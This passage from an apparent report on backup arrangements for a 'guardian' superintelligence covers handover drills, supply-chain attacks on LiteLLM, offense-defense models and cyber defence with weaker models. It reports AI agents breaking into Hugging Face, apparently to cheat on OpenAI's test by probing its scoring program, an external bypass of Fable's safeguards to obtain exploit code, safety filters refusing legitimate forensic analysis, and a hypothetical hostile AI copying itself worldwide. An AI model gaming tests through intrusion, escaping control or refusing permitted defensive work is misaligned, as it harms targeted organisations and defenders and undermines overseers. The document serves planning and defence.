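A second check helps a lot if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it has the same error rates and people switch only when both checks raise an alarm, false alarms fall to about one in 27 years, and about 69% of alarms are genuine. The pair would catch 81% of real failures, compared with 90% for one check alone. But if the same harmless events set off both checks, most of this gain disappears.

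People can also make their first response less disruptive than a full switch. They could start the tools and call in the staff while the guardian keeps running, and take control from it only once they have evidence of a real failure. This also protects against an enemy who sets off false alarms to face the weaker defender.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two AI models that were working normally, three days after their release. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, and Mythos 5 was the same model with fewer safeguards, for selected partners in cyber defence. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US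 Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in that result, though it also reported that government researchers agreed its safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

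Fable returned on 1 July, after 19 days. Mythos came back earlier for around 100 American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The government's order also seems to have affected one of its own agencies, since Financial Express' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic’s powerful AI models* mentions reports that the National Security Agency lost access to Mythos.

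Most users could easily fall back on Anthropic's older models. On the day of the order, GitHub (2026) told users of its programming assistant Copilot that Fable was no longer available but that Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 still were. These weaker models were already running and people knew how to use them, so switching took little more than choosing another model from a menu. But they were all made by Anthropic, so an order against the whole company would have removed them too.

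In IT Brew's *Should companies plan to switch AI models?*, Victor Wieczorek of GuidePoint Security suggests that companies consider a mix of new, older and open-weight models, with some running on their own machines. Tech Trenches says a second model is only "a hope" until someone has tested it on the actual work.

The suspension was a mild test of a fallback. Fable had been available for only three days, so hardly anyone could have forgotten how to work without it, and no catastrophe would have followed if it had stayed unavailable. A court, a government or its own operators might withdraw a guardian after it had been in charge for decades. Still, the case shows that a withdrawal can come without notice and for reasons unrelated to whether the system works.

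### A compromised switch

LiteLLM is a gateway, a program that sits between a company's software and its AI providers and can reroute requests when one provider fails. It therefore does part of the job of Simplex's switching logic. Attackers compromised LiteLLM twice in 2026.

In March, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public index from which programmers install Python software. The versions were available for about 40 minutes and contained code to steal passwords and keys, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, blamed a compromised copy of Trivy, a program LiteLLM had added to scan for security flaws. Trivy ran in the same environment as the release process, where it could read the long-lived credentials for publishing new versions.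 PyPI (2026) gave the same cause.

LiteLLM then separated the stages of its release process and strengthened its checks, but in October an attacker got in another way. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a master key the company had published by mistake in May. Staff noticed the mistake and removed the file containing the key, but never revoked the key itself. The attacker used it to steal a token that gave full control over the company's code, and then stole the tokens of two engineers.

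Releases normally needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. The company had relaxed that rule the same week to publish updates more often, letting any two engineers trigger and approve a release. The attacker used one stolen identity to trigger the malicious version and another to approve it. Wang notes that the first token would have let the attacker remove the rule anyway.

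The malicious version appeared at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October, and LiteLLM noticed shortly before 13:00. Removing the last copies took until 14:20, partly because LiteLLM had to wake the people with access to one of the registries. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, cites the security company Wiz's estimate of 49,000 downloads. The attacker was trying stolen cloud credentials within about four and a half hours of the upload. No affected organisation has publicly confirmed a breach.

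Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reported that the malware also searched the gateway's database for stored credentials. A company that had installed the gateway in case one provider failed could have exposed its keys for every provider. The switch for a fallback layer should therefore not hold the credentials for both the guardian and the tools, and it should rarely change. LiteLLM users who had kept to one exact version escaped the March attack, and customers of its private registry escaped the October one.

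The early explanations were also unreliable. Help Net Security reported on 22 October that LiteLLM suspected a recently patched vulnerability, and a day later Wang blamed the unrevoked key. People who take over from a guardian will probably have to act before they know why it failed, so their plan should work for several possible causes.

A guardian's switch would have better protection than a small company's software, but it would face more capable attackers. The comparison holds best for the human errors. Staff forgot to finish a task, and managers relaxed a safeguard because they were in a hurry. Both could easily happen in an organisation that guards a switch for decades without using it.

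### Air France 447

Even when the switch works, people may not be able to use the backup in time. Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. The 2012 final report by the BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, reconstructs what happened.

Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots could still control the aircraft, but the flight computers had switched to a reduced mode that no longer protected it from stalling, which is a loss of lift when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle. The airspeed readings were valid again within about a minute. Meanwhile the pilot at the controls had pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed and then stalled. It hit the water less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

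The automation had correctly detected that its data were unreliable and had handed over a flyable aircraft, but the crew never understood that the aircraft had stalled. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. The warning later stopped because the measured speed was so low that the computers rejected the data, and it started again when the pilot correctly lowered the nose. The BEA also found that the copilots had not been trained to fly manually or handle unreliable airspeed at high altitude.

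Other crews had lost their airspeed readings at cruising height and landed safely, so the accident does not show how often such handovers fail. People taking over from a guardian might also have days instead of minutes. But they too would have to deal with surprise, missing information and an unfamiliar way of working all at once. When control switches, their screens should show which protections have gone and which data they can no longer trust. The screens should also show when an alarm has stopped for lack of data, so that nobody mistakes the silence for a sign that things have improved.

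The operators would also need a current list of threats. The guardian could write one every day in plain language, and the operators could store it offline. This list would be enough if the guardian stopped working. But if the guardian had made a mistaken judgement, the list might contain the same mistake, so the operators would also need some instruments and informants of their own.

### Whether people stay skilled

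People may also lose their skills while a machine does the work. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares bowel examinations that experienced doctors at four Polish centres carried out without AI, in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced an AI that points out possible growths. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

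The study is observational, so something other than the AI may have caused the drop. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may have found less. Three months is also a short time for experienced specialists to lose a skill. With the AI's help, the same doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, still a lower rate than before the AI was introduced. That fits either explanation, because the AI may have partly made up for lost skill or a heavier workload.

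Operators of fallback tools would have AI assistance, but they would still need to recognise when a tool is wrong. They could lose that ability in the same way if they always saw the guardian's answer first. One disputed study is not enough to predict how fast this would happen. Planners should measure the operators' skill regularly instead of assuming that experts will keep it.

### Drills, staffing and routine use

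A guardian that failed once every ten years would give an operator three or four real handovers in a career, so nearly all of the operator's experience would have to come from drills. Some drills should come without warning and begin with missing or false data. In others, the right decision should be to leave the guardian in charge, because most alarms outside drills will be false. Everyone whose permission is needed for the switch should take part, so that the measured handover time includes the time spent reaching them.

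Drills can also provide evidence that the handover works, but only slowly. If 30 surprise drills in a row succeed, planners can be 95% confident that fewer than about 10% of such handovers would fail. To bring that figure down to 1%, they need about 300 successes in a row, which would take one team 25 years at one drill a month. Ten teams could do it in two and a half years, but the result would describe a typical team. In either case, the result would apply to real failures only if the drills resembled them.

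The layer also needs enough staff to respond at any hour. A week has 168 hours, so filling one post around the clock takes just over four people working 40 hours each, or more than five if leave, illness and training take up a fifth of their time. A centre with 20 such posts would employ about 105 people. Somebody on every shift should have the authority to order the switch. Joanna Chen, the security chief at the software company Dashlane, makes a similar point about ordinary companies, telling IT Brew that a person will be accountable when an AI system goes wrong and the organisation should know who that is.

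These people would have little to do while the guardian worked, so they need routine practice between drills. Letting them practice on real threats without the guardian would be dangerous. In the invented example, if the tools handled 5% of all demands as practice, they would miss about 10,400 in a million, four times as many as the guardian's outages and missed threats together.

A safer arrangement is for the operators and their tools to work on real threats in parallel with the guardian. Before seeing its answer, they would record what they would do, but the guardian would still be the one to act. This would let the operators practise without exposing anyone to their mistakes, and let planners learn how well the tools perform on the guardian's real work. The guardian's answer would not always be right, so independent experts would have to examine the disagreements.

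Parallel work cannot reproduce the pressure of being in charge. The operators could get some experience of that pressure by taking full responsibility for minor problems, such as small outbreaks that hospitals could contain even if the tools failed.

### Returning control

People may be eager to hand control back as soon as the guardian responds again, especially if the tools are performing poorly. That may be right after a simple outage, once engineers have found the cause. After a mistaken judgement, the guardian should first run in parallel with the tools while people keep control. As with the drills, 300 test cases without an error would show only that the failure rate is probably below about 1%. People would want a far lower rate from a guardian, so they would also need to understand what went wrong before handing control back.

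Anthropic restored its models gradually in 2026, returning Mythos to a limited group of organisations before reopening Fable to everyone. Fable came back with a new safety filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stopped more harmless programming requests, which Anthropic then passed to the weaker Opus 4.8. A repaired guardian could likewise have new weaknesses, so even operators who knew the old one well would have to test it again.

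People could return tasks to the guardian one at a time, beginning with those in which an error is easy to see and reverse. The conditions for returning control should be stricter than those for leaving the guardian in charge. Otherwise a guardian near the borderline would repeatedly lose and regain control, and each handover would bring delays and mistakes. The tools should keep running throughout, because a recent repair may not hold.

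## What makes a threat manageable for weaker tools

A quick handover to well-trained people achieves little if their tools cannot handle the threat. The earlier invented example assumed that 99% of threats were routine and 1% were extreme. Four questions help predict which threats will be extreme for a weaker system.

| Question | Easier for weaker tools | Harder for weaker tools |
|---|---|---|
| Does the threat adapt to the defence? | No, as with an asteroid | Yes, as with a cyberattack |
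| How much skill does the defence need? | A fixed amount | More than the opponent has |
| What takes up most of the response? | Physical work | Thinking |
| Does the response fit into the time available? | Yes, with room for delays | Only if nothing goes wrong |

If a threat develops faster than the response, the tools fail regardless of the answers to the other three questions. Those questions determine how much it matters that the tools are weaker than the guardian.

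### Enough skill, or more than an opponent

A fixed threat, such as an asteroid, does not adapt to what people do about it. Once weaker tools can calculate the asteroid's orbit accurately enough to plan a deflection, a guardian that calculates it a thousand times more accurately has little advantage.

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) model how AI abilities spread from the richest developers to everyone else. On many tasks, better performance eventually stops being useful. Programs that read handwritten digits, for example, passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a leading developer can hardly improve on them and others catch up. Catching up also gets cheaper. Training a program to label photographs with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. If a threat doesn't get harder to handle over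 time, later tools may therefore be able to handle it even if today's can't.

An adaptive opponent looks for whatever the defence does badly, so the defence must be more capable when the opponent is more skilled. Pilz and colleagues point out that a small lead can bring outsized rewards when success depends only on beating a rival. In automated trading, for instance, a slightly faster firm can exploit tiny price differences before anyone else. Cheaper training helps the defence less against an adaptive opponent, because attackers benefit from it too.

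The fallback tools have to outdo only the attackers, who may be much weaker than the guardian. If the guardian had capped the capabilities of every AI system except the fallback tools, those tools might be the strongest AI still running when it stopped. Their operators could then use better models than the attackers had, or run more copies of them. This lead would shrink once nobody enforced the cap, which is another reason to keep an outage short. In some fields, even a clear lead is not enough. Pilz and colleagues observe that a very capable protein predictor may fail to find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a somewhat weaker one.

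Defending against adaptive opponents is not always a contest of skill. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) recalls that Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, thought a very simple bomb was possible. His remarks prompted at least two people to produce plausible designs. As far as anyone knows, nobody has built one, perhaps because fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs, is hard to get. A cleverer bomb design would not make that material harder to guard, although cleverer thieves would.

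### When both sides do more

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask who gains when attackers and defenders both increase their efforts. One of their models concerns software with N hidden flaws, to which nobody adds new ones. Each side searches at random, and one unit of effort finds one flaw on average. The attacker can use only flaws that the defender has not found, so

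expected usable flaws = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

where A is the attacker's effort and D the defender's. If there are 100 flaws and each side spends 10 units, the attacker can expect 9 usable flaws. At 50 units each the number rises to 25, at 90 it falls back to 9, and at 100 it reaches zero. More effort on both sides first helps the attacker and then the defender.

Once the defender has found every flaw, the attacker has nothing left to use, even with a hundred times the defender's effort. This is encouraging for weaker tools, because a defender who can cover everything needs only a fixed amount of defence, even against an opponent who adapts. Until coverage is complete, a stronger attacker keeps an advantage. If the tools have found 90 of 100 flaws, an attacker who finds all 100 can still use the other 10.

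The model also assumes that either side could find any flaw by searching long enough. If the tools cannot recognise the subtlest 5% of flaws, they will never find them, and only a more capable attacker would. The tools' builders therefore need to know whether the tools are slow or unable to find some flaws at all.

Garfinkel and Dafoe list conditions that are together sufficient for this pattern. With too little defence, some points stay open to attack. Full defence at any one point stops an attack there, enough investment provides full defence at every point, and an attack that succeeds nowhere fails as a whole. The assumption that a defender can cover every point is often the doubtful one. A warship under missile attack, for example, can expect this many hits:

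expected hits = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

Here A is the number of attacking missiles, D the number of interceptors, P the chance that an interceptor destroys its target, and Q the chance that a surviving missile hits the ship. Suppose the ship fires two interceptors at each missile, P is 80% and Q is 100%. Then 4 missiles out of 100 hit the ship, and 40 out of 1,000. A solid wall of interceptors would change the result, but the interceptors would interfere with one another. A fallback layer would have the same problem with any opponent who can launch many separate attacks and needs only one to succeed.

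Coverage takes time as well. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, model a defender who finds and repairs weaknesses in rounds. Suppose there are N possible attacks, and each round the defender has at least a probability ε of finding any given attack that still works. If repairs succeed and later changes never undo them, the defender will have covered every attack with probability 1 − δ after ln(N/δ)/ε rounds. Covering 1,000 attacks with 95% probability takes about 100 rounds when ε is 10% and about 990 when it is 1%. Weaker tools with the lower ε would therefore take ten times as long to provide the same protection, provided that no attack is wholly beyond them.

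If new attacks keep becoming possible, a defender can eventually counter each one and still never be protected against all of them at once. During an outage, operators could make defense easier by postponing any change that might enable new attacks.

These results help only defenders who make the effort, as *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out about the work of Garfinkel and Dafoe. A society that had relied on a guardian for decades might have very little defence of its own when the guardian stopped.

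### Whether one victory is enough

A more pessimistic argument starts from a world with many powerful AI systems, some of them hostile. If attackers can take over or destroy civilisation by winning in a single domain, such as biological weapons, good defences in every other domain are useless. Nielsen has a similar worry and draws a comparison with fire, which anyone can start for nothing. He cites an estimate that the United States spent $273 billion on fire protection in 2014 and still lost $55 billion to fire.

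Being able to choose the domain doesn't mean that attackers usually win. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) says that defence has historically had the advantage in military conflict generally. Attackers also face barriers within each domain. An attacker who wants to use a biological weapon has to obtain a design, make the agent, avoid detection and release it, so a defender can prevent the attack by stopping any one of these steps.

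Suppose there are five routes to catastrophe, each with four barriers, and each barrier independently stops half of all attempts. An attempt on one route has a 1 in 16 chance of success. An attacker who tries every route once has about a 28% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 97% if each route had only one barrier.

The pessimistic argument still holds when one route is poorly guarded. If four routes have four barriers each and the fifth has only one, the attacker's chance of success rises to 61%. The argument also regains much of its force when the attacker can fail without consequence. Even if all five routes have four barriers, ten attempts on each would give the attacker about a 96% chance of succeeding at least once. Barriers therefore protect best when a failed attempt exposes the attacker or uses up something scarce. They must also fail independently, because four barriers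 that open to the same stolen identity protect no better than a single barrier.

The number of barriers matters especially for weaker tools because their operators can choose where to stop an opponent. They don't have to match the opponent at designing pathogens if they can detect the equipment purchases. Adding a barrier to the least protected route will often protect more than improving the tools on a route that already has several barriers.

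Attackers also have an advantage because they can break the law, while the tools' operators have to obey it. The operators can count on public money, official cooperation and people's trust, but they may need emergency legal powers that legislators would have to grant in advance.

### Physical work and time

The slowness of weaker tools matters less when physical work takes up most of the response. Suppose a guardian can plan a response in one day and the tools need 60 days. If construction and transport then take 300 days, the whole response takes 301 days with the guardian and 360 with the tools, about 20% longer. If the physical work takes only three days, the response takes 4 days with the guardian and 63 with the tools, almost 16 times as long.

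This comparison assumes that both plans need the same physical work, but a guardian might find a method that avoids most of the construction. It might also own the factories and robots that do the work, in which case an outage would slow the physical work too. Operators would have to know which machines they could run without the guardian.

Planning and physical work take up only part of the total time. People first have to notice the failure and take control, and the response must be complete before the harm becomes irreversible. A threat that leaves 400 days would give the tools in the slower example only 40 days for everything else. People can sometimes gain time with simple measures, such as isolating a network or closing a border, even when their tools cannot yet solve the underlying problem.

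How quickly the harm builds up also matters. In their numerical experiments, Majumdar and Chavan found that faster repair can shorten a security breach without making one less likely. Shortening a breach is valuable if the damage grows by the day, but it helps little if the attacker needs only a minute to copy a weapon design. Tools that are good at response but poor at prevention are therefore better suited to threats that do their damage gradually.

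### Danger that grows under protection

A guardian would change the threats that its backup has to handle. Nielsen argues that the fundamental danger of superintelligence is the power it confers, whether people or runaway machines use that power. Deep knowledge of nature serves good and bad purposes alike. Quantum mechanics led to much of modern medicine and computing, and also to nuclear weapons. A superintelligence could speed up discovery so much that it soon uncovers "recipes for ruin", his term for cheap and easily made technologies that could end humanity or kill most people. Without it, people might take centuries to find them, or never find them.

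An obedient guardian would not remove this danger and might conceal it. People who trusted it to catch every misuse could reasonably permit technologies that would otherwise be reckless. They might put small reactors containing fissile material in every town because the guardian watched each one. During an outage, bomb-making would no longer be limited by a scarcity of fissile material, and the weaker tools would have thousands of sites to watch. Levees can have a similar effect. They hold back ordinary floods, which encourages people to build behind them, so a flood that overtops them destroys more.

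Suppose a guarded civilisation adopts one technology every ten years that only the guardian can keep safe, and that each has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe in a year without the guardian. A one-year outage would then carry a 5% risk after ten years, 23% after fifty and 64% after two hundred. The backup tools could therefore become badly inadequate even if they still worked as well as they did at launch.

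*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models a milder version of this for a single firm. Once AI is risky enough to justify any spending on defence, the firm's best defence spending per unit of AI is √(λθ) − 1, where θ is the AI's capability and λ is the size of the loss from a breach. If λθ rises from 4 to 16, that spending triples. Similarly, a fallback layer on a fixed budget would presumably fall behind as the technology around it became more powerful.

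Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, present an argument against safety measures. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so if she gets it, she will probably die instead of breaking a few bones. Similarly, they argue, a safety measure that postpones the first AI disaster makes it worse, because AI becomes more powerful in the meantime. The argument has four premises: a disaster is certain to happen, a later one will be worse, safety measures make it later, and people should not do what they expect to make things worse. They present the argument as a puzzle and ask readers which premise is false.

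A guardian superintelligence seems likely to fail eventually. Even with a 1% chance of breaking down in any year, it would have an 87% chance of doing so at least once in 200 years. The backup could also become likely to fail eventually if people allowed more dangerous technologies because they knew it was there.

There are two good replies to this argument, though. If the guardian broke down, tools that held out until it returned would still prevent a disaster, which Cappelen and colleagues define as an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people. The argument also covers only the first disaster. Cappelen and colleagues themselves describe a terrorist who plans to destroy a village, then a town, then a city. Saving the village makes the first attack larger, but it is obviously right if the other two will happen anyway. A guardian that prevented a century of plagues and wars might likewise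 be worth having even if its eventual failure was severe.

Some protections also survive an outage. A program whose flaws the guardian has fixed stays fixed when the guardian stops, and vaccines, strong buildings and stores of food remain too. Nielsen favours developing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones, and a guardian could do the same. Danger grows under a guardian's protection mainly when it keeps people safe by watching constantly and leaves behind nothing that works without it.

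### Limits tied to the backup

In a version of the climber's story that better suits a fallback layer, Cappelen and colleagues imagine fixing handles to the rock. The handles make the climb easier and give the climber something to grab as she falls, so she may fall from higher up and still be hurt less. But they only help up to the height where they end, so she should not climb above the last one.

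People would permit a dangerous technology only if their tools could contain its misuse without the guardian, a limit similar to the recoverable region in the Simplex architecture. Before approving a technology, operators would test the tools in exercises that excluded the guardian. If the tools failed too often, the technology's developers would have to add a physical barrier, such as a scarce ingredient under separate guard, or wait for better tools. As the tools improved, people could permit more dangerous technologies. Pilz and colleagues similarly recommend that today's governments watch for AI capabilities that heavily favour attackers and prepare early to restrict their spread.

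The rule would mean giving up real benefits. A new technology might cure a common disease as well as create a weapon, and its supporters would point out that the guardian had never let anyone misuse it. Many small exceptions, each of which looked safe while the guardian was running, would probably erode the rule. Writing the rule into the guardian's instructions would make exceptions harder, but it would rely on the guardian to enforce a precaution against its own failure.

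The limit would also work much better for equipment than for knowledge. Inspectors can count reactors, and an outage would not suddenly give anyone more of them. A recipe for ruin that needs only ordinary materials is dangerous as soon as somebody knows it. To cover such recipes, the limit would have to apply to the guardian's own research, or at least to what it publishes, and people would have to decide, without knowing the answers, which questions it should leave alone.

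Improving the tools to raise the limit also has risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that AI developed for defence can also speed up offence, sometimes in unpredictable ways, and that many questions remain about how to steer the balance between them. If someone stole an improved fallback tool, it could become one of the threats it was meant to counter.

### A hostile guardian

No builder could sensibly design fallback tools to defeat a guardian that had turned against people, because it would adapt to the tools, outthink them, act faster than their operators and choose when to begin. If it had copied itself to data centres around the world, people might have to shut down much of the internet to stop it. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, examines that option and two others: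 a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, which would disable electronics over a wide area, and specialised tool AI deployed against the rogue system. Fallback tools might serve as that tool AI, but only as a desperate measure. People could do more by limiting what the guardian controls before it turns hostile. They could keep weapons, water and electricity under manual control, and store the archive of tools disconnected from any network. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* cites an optimistic RAND paper on designing such safeguards for critical infrastructure, and adds that they would also protect against people who misuse an obedient superintelligence. Governments can also rehearse how they would respond. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report on four runs of an exercise in which participants, acting as the US president's senior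 security advisers, had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

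## Cyber defence with weaker models

Weaker AI tools ought to struggle more with a cyberattack than with an asteroid, because a cyberattack can adapt to the defence. In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, used a weaker AI model to investigate an intrusion by stronger ones.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

The intruders were AI agents running on OpenAI's models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had switched off the models' safeguards to test how well they could find and exploit software flaws, but nobody had told the agents to attack another company. According to the defenders' account, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agents got in through a malicious dataset, collected credentials and spread through several groups of internal computers over a weekend.

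Hugging Face uses language models to pick out suspicious security records, because a company of its size produces far more records than its staff can read. Several of the signals the models flagged were related, which exposed the intrusion. The company contained it before OpenAI got in touch, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions*.

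The staff then had to work out what the agents had done from a log of more than 17,000 actions. At 30 seconds per action, one person would have needed over 140 hours. Hugging Face first sent the material to leading commercial models over the internet, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run it, and Hugging Face ran this one on its own machines. With its help, the staff reconstructed the timeline, identified the credentials that the agents had touched and separated real damage from decoys. This analysis took hours instead of the usual days and kept the attack data inside the company.

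This incident most resembles a guardian failing by refusing to help. The stronger models were running and could presumably have read the log, but their providers' rules stopped them. The weaker model was useful because it was available. Other defenders have had the same trouble. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told SC Media that he still uses the older Opus 4.6 because newer models increasingly block legitimate analysis. OpenAI later accepted Hugging Face into a programme for trusted users. Having such access before the incident might have prevented the refusals, but it would not have helped if the models had been offline. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable model checked and ready on their own machines before an incident.

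However, GLM-5.2 analysed a record of the intrusion afterwards, which is easier than stopping an attack. The record was also unusually good. Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 actions from logs that the agent had left on a service for running code, and a careful attacker would have deleted or falsified those logs. After this and similar incidents, Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned in a statement that detection after the fact "will not be enough".

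The attack also had a narrow aim. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's conclusion that the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat on OpenAI's test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked. They took three partial sets of solutions to a different test, and Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered any public model. But they spent about two and a half days inside its systems, which would have given a destructive attacker plenty of time. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches someone within minutes on any day, which suggests that the people were slower than the models that weekend.

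GLM-5.2 was not far behind the attackers either. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) rated GLM-5.2's cyber skills as similar to those of Opus 4.6, a closed model released only five months before the intrusion. A guardian's backup might face an opponent much more capable than it is.

### A lag of four to seven months

Researchers usually measure the gap between open-weight and closed models as a lag, the time since the best closed models were at the same level. In May 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI used an index that combines many capability tests and found that the best open-weight models released since January trailed by four months on average.

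The lag in cyber skills is similar or slightly longer. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, Britain's AI Security Institute tested models on 70 short tasks, each requiring a particular skill, and in simulated networks where they had to carry out a whole attack. On the short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In the simulated networks, it matched one released nearly seven months earlier. The institute had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the open models had been catching up.

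It is unclear whether they have come any closer since then. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, was six to seven months behind on cyber skills in October 2026, but the US National Institute of Standards and Technology put it about four months behind, as reported in The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

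These lags can correspond to very different gaps in performance. The first two rows below come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which compared another Chinese open-weight model with the strongest American ones. The Straits Times reported the other two, which came from the security company Irregular and from Anthropic.

| Test | Open-weight models | Closed models |
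|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in a 32-step attack on a simulated company | GLM-5.2: 11; Kimi K3: 17 | 28.5 |
| Attacks that gained full control, using 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | Kimi K3: 0 | 20 |
| Irregular's multi-stage attacks completed | GLM-5.3: 3 of 13 | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10, on a different set |
| Working attacks in Anthropic's tests | GLM-5.3: 12% of attempts | Mythos: 14% |

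GLM-5.3 is almost level with Mythos in the last row, but Kimi K3 is far behind the leaders in the second. A planner who knew only that a tool was "six months behind" could not tell which kind of result to expect. In the first row, GLM-5.2 got on average about a third of the way through an attack on a simulated company, yet in the Hugging Face case it could analyse the record of a real attack.

A lag in months can also be converted into a ratio of task lengths. Lyptus Research measures a cyber task's length by the hours a human expert would need, and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that this length has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024 and that open models are 5.7 months behind. Open models can therefore manage tasks about half as long. Help Net Security's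 *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports AISI's February 2026 estimate of a doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a lag of four to seven months means that the leading models can manage tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long.

Defenders might make up a factor of two or three by spending more, though attackers can raise their budgets too. Lyptus found that one closed model, GPT-5.3 Codex, could handle tasks of 10.5 hours instead of 3.1 when allowed to process and write five times as much text. Open models are also cheaper. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for the open model GLM-5.2.

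### Why months say little about a superintelligence

The ratios above depend on how fast the leading models improve. If the length of task they can handle doubles every six months, a backup that is six months behind can handle tasks half as long as its opponent can. If AI systems took over AI research and the doubling time fell to two weeks, a six-month lag would equal 13 doublings, and the opponent could handle tasks about 8,000 times as long. The measure would probably stop working before then, because it relies on the hours a human expert would need, which can't be estimated for tasks no human could do.

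Models can also go from consistently failing a test to consistently passing it within a few months. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong protections and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI expected no model released in 2026 to break through. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, succeeded in every run it finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. A typical successful run by the newer model took about 15 hours and cost $168.

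Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives several reasons why this result does not prove that AI can break into any well-protected organisation. No security team was watching the network, one important Windows protection was off, and a mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. However, GPT-5.6 Sol made no progress on the same network. A fallback tool that trailed an attacker's AI by a similar gap might be unable to anticipate a whole class of attacks.

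The lag has stayed at a few months partly because the followers are free to catch up. They can hire people from the leading companies, read published research and train on the leading models' output. The builders of a guardian's backup would have to give up training on such output to keep the tools independent. A guardian that capped other AI systems would also prevent most of the other ways of catching up, so the backup's lag could be far longer.

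### Finding and repairing flaws

Defenders do not need all of an attacker's skills. In an essay on Mythos, Epoch AI separates finding a flaw from building an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to do damage. An attacker has to do both, but a defender can find and repair a flaw without an exploit, although a working one helps to show that the flaw is real. Kimi K3's score of zero out of 41 came from a test of exploit building in which the model already knew about the flaws, so the score is weak evidence of how well the model could help a defender find them.

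The largest public test of automatic repair was the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In the final, in August 2025, seven teams entered systems that combined language models with older methods of program analysis and had to work without human help. DARPA had planted 70 flaws in widely used open-source software. It reported that together the systems found 54 of these and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that DARPA had not planted, and supplied repairs for 11. The average cost per task was about $152.

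Those are good results for models that are now far behind the best, but an attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw. An attacker who found three of the 70 planted flaws at random would have had about a 77% chance of finding at least one that no system had repaired. The totals also combine seven teams' work, so a defender with only one of the systems would have left more flaws unrepaired.

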